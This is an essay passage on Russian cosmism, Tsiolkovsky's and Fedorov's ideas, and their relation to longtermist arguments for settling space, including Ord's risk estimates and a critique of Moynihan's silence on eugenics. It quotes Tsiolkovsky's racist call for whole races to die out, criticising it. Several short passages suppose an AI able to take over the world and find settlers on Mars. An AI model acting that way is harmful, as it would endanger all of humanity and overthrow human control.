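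In an essay on ethics finished in 1918, Tsiolkovsky applied the same reasoning to race. He wrote that he did not want to live the life of what he called the lowest races, and named Black people, Indians and Papuans. He concluded that the good of every atom, even a Papuan's, required those races to die out. Siddiqi, who quotes the passage, notes that eugenics was then fashionable among Western intellectuals.

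This does not follow from the theory of living atoms. If some people live badly, improving their lives would help their atoms as much as getting rid of those people would. Tsiolkovsky also had to assume that whole races live badly by nature, a racist premise with no basis in his physics.

Moynihan credits Tsiolkovsky with wanting to secure humanity, but Tsiolkovsky did not want humanity to stay as it was. According to Siddiqi, he expected settlers to evolve into an immortal species that could live in open space on sunlight, and eventually into a kind of radiation, with "lower" organisms left behind or destroyed. The asteroid-dwellers in his 1895 fiction already resemble the first stage. In the original text, they promise the narrator that he will one day be like them, blissful and free of passion, and then tell him to die and be reborn on Earth. Siddiqi dates Tsiolkovsky's philosophy from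 the mid-1910s, but some of its themes were in this fiction twenty years earlier. Tsiolkovsky would also have prevented many people from having descendants, whereas Fedorov's Common Task was meant to bring back every ancestor.

### Who launched Russian cosmism?

The two men are often paired despite their very different aims. Siddiqi argues that later writers built the movement in retrospect. The phrase "Russian cosmism" came into circulation only around 1970, and Siddiqi thinks it probably first appeared in print in a Soviet encyclopedia published in 1970. In the late 1970s, a group led by the scholar Svetlana Semenova took it up to promote Fedorov. The literature grew enormously in the 1990s, when some Russian nationalists embraced it. Its authors found similar ideas in several thinkers and treated the resemblance as evidence of a movement.

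The main evidence that Tsiolkovsky knew Fedorov personally comes from Tsiolkovsky's years in Moscow, when he used a library where Fedorov worked. In an autobiography published posthumously in 1939, Tsiolkovsky says he met Fedorov there. Later writers turned this into a friendship in which Fedorov taught the young Tsiolkovsky about space travel. But Siddiqi checked the pencil manuscript and found that Tsiolkovsky had written only that he "noticed" one of the employees. An early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well reported in 1940, citing his family, that Tsiolkovsky learned of Fedorov's philosophy as an adult, from magazine articles.

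A journalist who had talked with Tsiolkovsky claimed in the 1960s that Tsiolkovsky heard of Fedorov's ideas about ten years after their publication. That would be roughly 1916 or 1923, depending on which of the two volumes the journalist meant, and either date is long after the asteroid stories and the rocket equation. Tsiolkovsky himself said that his interest in rockets began with Jules Verne.

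Siddiqi's case is weaker where it relies on Tsiolkovsky mentioning Fedorov only once in all his writings. Siddiqi also shows that Tsiolkovsky borrowed freely from mystics and German philosophers without always naming them, so the single mention proves little. Siddiqi thinks Tsiolkovsky more than likely knew of Fedorov's book. The book could have influenced Tsiolkovsky's later philosophy, but unless the two men actually talked in the 1870s, it is hard to see how Fedorov could have influenced anything Tsiolkovsky wrote in the 1890s.

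Siddiqi doesn't dispute Moynihan's claim that both men called for people to settle space. But his criticism rules out the word "launched", because there was no movement to join in the 1890s.

Moynihan's history of the idea might be stronger if it didn't rely on cosmism as a movement. If two men who had never exchanged ideas both began to think about life after the Earth at about the same time, that suggests something in the science of their day prompted them. This would support his history better than if one had taught the other. But the support would be modest, because Tsiolkovsky reached the idea while still believing that the universe was full of life.

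## The same reasoning in longtermist arguments

While Tsiolkovsky was still publishing booklets in Kaluga, two British scientists described futures much like his. In *The Last Judgment* (1927), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined humans taking so much power from the tides that the Moon eventually comes too close and breaks up, ending life on Earth. Meanwhile, a minority has bred a new kind of human to live on Venus. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal proposed hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. He expected the most ambitious people to replace most of their bodies with machinery and spread to the stars. Everyone else would keep the Earth, which might become a human zoo run so well that they wouldn't realize they were in one.

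Moynihan (2020), in *Can Intelligence Escape its Terrestrial Past?*, traces the idea, from Haldane to the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, that intelligence must outgrow its evolutionary past to secure its furthest future.

### Who learned from whom

Like Tsiolkovsky, Haldane and Bernal imagined redesigned bodies, and Bernal's globes resemble Tsiolkovsky's artificial habitats. These similarities are weak evidence that Haldane and Bernal borrowed from the Russians, because anyone who had read Darwin and thought about rockets could have had the same ideas. The keywords of Moynihan's article include Haldane and Bernal but neither Russian.

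Later links are easier to document. Freeman Dyson gave a lecture in Bernal's honour in 1972 and named it after Bernal's book. In the 1960s the American engineer Dandridge Cole had proposed living inside hollowed-out asteroids, and in 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill published plans for giant rotating cylinders. One of his smaller designs, for about ten thousand people, is still called the "Bernal sphere".

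O'Neill also acknowledged Tsiolkovsky as a forerunner in *The High Frontier* (1976), but he may have discovered him only after having the idea himself. By his own account, O'Neill started by asking his students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for a growing industrial civilisation. He mainly wanted room, solar energy and less damage to the Earth. These aims are closer to Tsiolkovsky's complaint about wasted sunlight than to his worry about a dying sun.

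Longtermist philosophers come from a different intellectual tradition than the cosmists. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* quotes the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in 1874 that for a utilitarian, letting humanity die out would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit cited Sidgwick's view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all the generations that might have followed.

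Bostrom later quoted this comparison in his work on existential risk, and the philosopher Toby Ord studied under Parfit at Oxford. Bostrom also discussed Haldane and Bernal in a 2005 history of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Documented links therefore connect Sidgwick to Ord, and Haldane and Bernal to Bostrom, without relying on Fedorov or Tsiolkovsky.

### The dead and the unborn

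Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a central moral priority of our time. In *Uncommon Tasks*, published in The Latecomer, Jonathan Ratcliffe describes the three ideas behind it: future people matter as much as people alive now, there could be an enormous number of them, and our actions can predictably affect how well their lives go. Ratcliffe contrasts this concern for future people with Fedorov's belief that we have a duty to the dead.

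The difference affects how much there is to lose. Fedorov's debt was finite because it covered only people who had lived. Ratcliffe cites an estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled space and got a far larger number.

He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies has 10^13 stars, and that computers built around each star could carry out 10^42 operations per second. He took 10^17 operations per second as enough to run a human mind. Then the number of minds that could exist at one time is:

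10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer simulated people. For biological humans, Bostrom assumed ten billion per star, which gives 10^23. Ćirković thinks even 10^38 is conservative and prefers 10^46.

Bostrom concluded that there is a strong reason to make sure humanity settles space eventually, but almost no reason to hurry. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste only a small fraction of what they offer, perhaps one per cent, while extinction would waste all of it. For a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years.

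Fedorov could also accept a delay, though for a different reason. More people would die in the meantime, but nobody would be lost for good as long as someone eventually resurrected them. In both arguments, extinction would make the loss permanent.

Fedorov's and the longtermists' arguments have different weak points. Many philosophers deny that we can wrong people by never creating them, and if they are right, no one loses anything when Bostrom's 10^38 lives are never lived. Fedorov's argument avoids this problem because the dead were real people who had children. But longtermists only need future people to be born in the usual way (or, in Bostrom's larger estimate, to run on computers), while Fedorov needed science to bring back the dead.

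Contemporary longtermists are also less sure than Fedorov about what to do in space. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill argues that doubling a civilisation's size or lifespan doubles its value, and he bases a moral case for settling space on this. But he worries about value lock-in, in which one set of values takes hold and lasts for an extremely long time. He would like humanity to spend many centuries thinking before it spreads to the stars. Ratcliffe suggests that MacAskill might see a single compulsory project like the Common Task as something to avoid locking in.

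### How much safety a second planet buys

The case for dispersal is that people on one planet would survive a catastrophe on another. How much this helps depends on how many of the dangers are common-cause risks, which could destroy every human settlement at once, however far apart they are.

Suppose that in a given century there is a chance *c* of a common-cause disaster. If none happens, each settlement still has a separate chance *q* of being wiped out by something local. With *n* settlements, the chance of losing them all is:

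P = c + (1 − c)q^n

The first term is the disaster that reaches everyone. The second is the chance that there is no such disaster but every settlement has its own bad luck in the same century. If *c* and *q* are both 0.5 per cent, the results are:

| Settlements | Chance of losing all of them in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9975% |
| 2 | 0.5025% |
| 3 | 0.5000% |

The second settlement halves the risk, but the third reduces it by almost nothing more. Even a thousand settlements would leave the 0.5 per cent risk from causes that affect them all.

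The numbers are illustrative, and the formula ignores resettlement, which would matter a great deal over many centuries. Survivors on Mars could return to a ruined Earth, so a civilisation with several settlements could keep replacing the ones it lost. The formula also assumes that settlements can survive without each other. If a Mars colony needs spare parts from Earth, anything that destroys the Earth destroys the colony a little later, and most of *q* becomes part of *c*.

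In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his best guesses for the chance that different dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The last column below is not from Ord and gives a judgement about a self-sufficient settlement on Mars.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Would Mars help? |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | Mostly |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
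| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Perhaps, with quarantine |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | Doubtful |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | Unknown |

Ord put the total risk at about 1 in 6. Even on the generous assumption that a settlement already existed and removed every risk in the table except the last two, by his figures the total would fall only from about 16 per cent to 13 per cent. Removing the natural risks alone, including the asteroids and supervolcanoes people usually mention, would hardly change it.

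Mars is a doubtful refuge from AI because distance within the solar system gives little protection against anything that can travel as a signal, and radio reaches Mars in minutes. An AI able to take over the Earth would probably not need much longer than that to find the settlers. They might also have brought the AI with them.

Ord hasn't replaced these numbers, and in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he said that none of them had moved very far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with no clear direction for pandemics and AI. In an interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he called the case for danger from AI "certainly less speculative now". Some specialists are more worried. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance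 that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Ord's estimate for an AI catastrophe is about as high, but it covers a period ten times as long and includes disasters that people survive. Harford is sceptical of such figures in general, and they are all personal judgements, but they would have to be very wrong before asteroids became the main reason to leave Earth.

Timing is a further problem for those who want to leave Earth to avoid extinction. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038. Foust (2026), reviewing the philosopher Ben Bramble's book *Lunacy*, dismisses a city of a million people on Mars within 25 years as unrealistic, and even that schedule would finish the city more than a decade after 2038. Bramble rejects the idea of "backing up" humanity off Earth. Foust thinks much of the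 book misses its target, but he agrees that living on the Moon or Mars is far harder than living on Earth. Ord's own remedies are a moratorium on superintelligence and an agreement between the United States and China.

The cosmists' argument is stronger over much longer periods. A natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would end humanity after about a million years on average, and treaties cannot stop the sun from ageing. But at a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would last only about six centuries on average. Natural dangers will become humanity's main problem only if people first reduce the dangers they create themselves.

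### War between the worlds

In a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that settling space would create new dangers. People on different worlds would evolve into different species, with their own politics, religions and ways of thinking. They would fear each other, as Thomas Hobbes expected of people without a common ruler, and end up in constant anxiety or war. Torres adds that they might have weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. Torres is a critic of longtermism but agrees with Moynihan, in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026), that people in the West long thought humanity indestructible.

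In terms of the formula, Torres is saying that *c* rises with *n*. Even a small rise could cancel the benefit of a second settlement. If founding one raised the common-cause risk from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the total risk would be back at 1 per cent.

Ćirković replied in the same journal with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. His strongest arguments are about the physics. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy released by converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy. He also argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage over attackers who had to cross interstellar space, and that nobody would go to such trouble for plunder while billions of stars lay undefended.

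He also complains that Torres treats all colonisation alike. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, so settlers on Mars could stay in touch with Earth. Only people separated by thousands of light years would drift apart in the way Torres describes. This is a good reply about Mars, but settlements close enough to remain one society could also suffer many of the same disasters.

Ćirković's other arguments are less convincing. He says that aggression comes from natural selection, so "postbiological" beings will leave it behind. He concedes that their goals and ideologies could still conflict, but says Torres must show that this would lead to war. He also claims that if diversity causes war, Torres ought to want to suppress it on Earth as well, which would justify tyranny. Torres could answer that diverse peoples on Earth can at least share laws and institutions, while great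 distances in space would prevent this.

The two also have different periods in mind. Ćirković cites a chance of roughly one in a hundred million per year that an asteroid destroys humanity, which matches Ord's estimate of one in a million per century. Ćirković concludes from natural dangers like this that, without space technology, humanity can survive for only a minuscule part of the Earth's remaining habitable time. His asteroid figure doesn't support such a strong claim, because it implies an average wait of 100 million years, perhaps a tenth of that time. Other natural disasters strengthen his case, but it still concerns the very distant future.

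### Moynihan on the space billionaires

Moynihan does not think that his history supports the billionaires who want to leave Earth. Jeff Bezos hopes people will eventually live in O'Neill's cylinders, and Elon Musk wants a city on Mars so that a catastrophe on Earth needn't kill everyone. In July 2021, when Bezos and Richard Branson flew to space, Moynihan wrote in the Guardian, according to Harper's summary, that such "space barons" were abdicating responsibility for the crises on Earth. According to Jago News 24, he also thinks the argument for going to space to save humanity is weaker than the billionaires claim, especially now.

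Harper finds this hard to reconcile with *X-Risk*, which he says shares the techno-optimism of the tycoons Moynihan criticises. He quotes its suggestion, near the end, that maturity may mean realising "we must leave Earth and our evolutionary past behind". But the two positions are compatible. By Bostrom's reasoning, someone who wants humanity to reach the stars eventually should be especially annoyed by people who neglect the Earth to get there a century sooner. Harper is right, though, that Moynihan shares the tycoons' hopes and disagrees with them mainly about priorities and timing.

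Moynihan was also close to the people he wrote about. He worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom helped to found, and Harper calls him its informal in-house historian. Moynihan told Hear This Idea that he wanted to counter suspicious kinds of history by showing "places where clear progress has been made". A historian looking for progress might easily overlook the less admirable parts of the story.

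Harper's more serious charge is that the word "eugenics" never appears in Moynihan's *X-Risk*, although many of the people who worried about human extinction in the early twentieth century were eugenicists. The book describes Haldane's eugenics as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". In *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagined a future in which civilisation would have collapsed because "the less desirable members of the population" were having more children, had people not started growing embryos outside the womb. Harper doesn't mention that Haldane gave these words to a rather stupid undergraduate of the future. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics humanity would gradually destroy itself. Olaf Stapledon, whom Moynihan admires, gave a radio talk in 1931 about eugenic futures and the accidents that might wipe humanity out.

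This evidence shows that concern about extinction and enthusiasm for eugenics often went together. It doesn't show that the first leads to the second, and Harper doesn't accuse today's researchers of wanting what the eugenicists wanted. He points out that Haldane opposed imperialism and Huxley opposed the Nazis. But he argues that a history that counts such people among those who worked against extinction has to address what they proposed. Moynihan himself recommends "bioenhancement" as the path to the future, so it is hard to excuse leaving out their proposals as irrelevant.

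Ord, by contrast, brought the subject up himself in his conversation with Wiblin. He recalled that intellectuals around 1900 expected everyone to practise eugenics once they had the means. People got the means but mostly didn't use them, because they had come to think eugenics was wrong. Ord takes this as evidence that moral change could also stop reckless AI research.

Harper's main examples are all British, and he says British eugenics had grander ambitions than the American kind. Tsiolkovsky's proposals to breed some people and eliminate others were at least as grand, so the charge extends to Russia and in one respect becomes worse. Haldane and Huxley advocated eugenics to save civilisation. Tsiolkovsky wanted to spare his atoms from living in miserable bodies, so he would have had a reason to eliminate people even if humanity had been safe. If Harper is right about the missing word, *X-Risk*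 doesn't apply it to Tsiolkovsky either.

The charge doesn't apply to Fedorov, whose Common Task included everyone. Fedorov never explained how he would have dealt with the wicked, a question The Latecomer raises.
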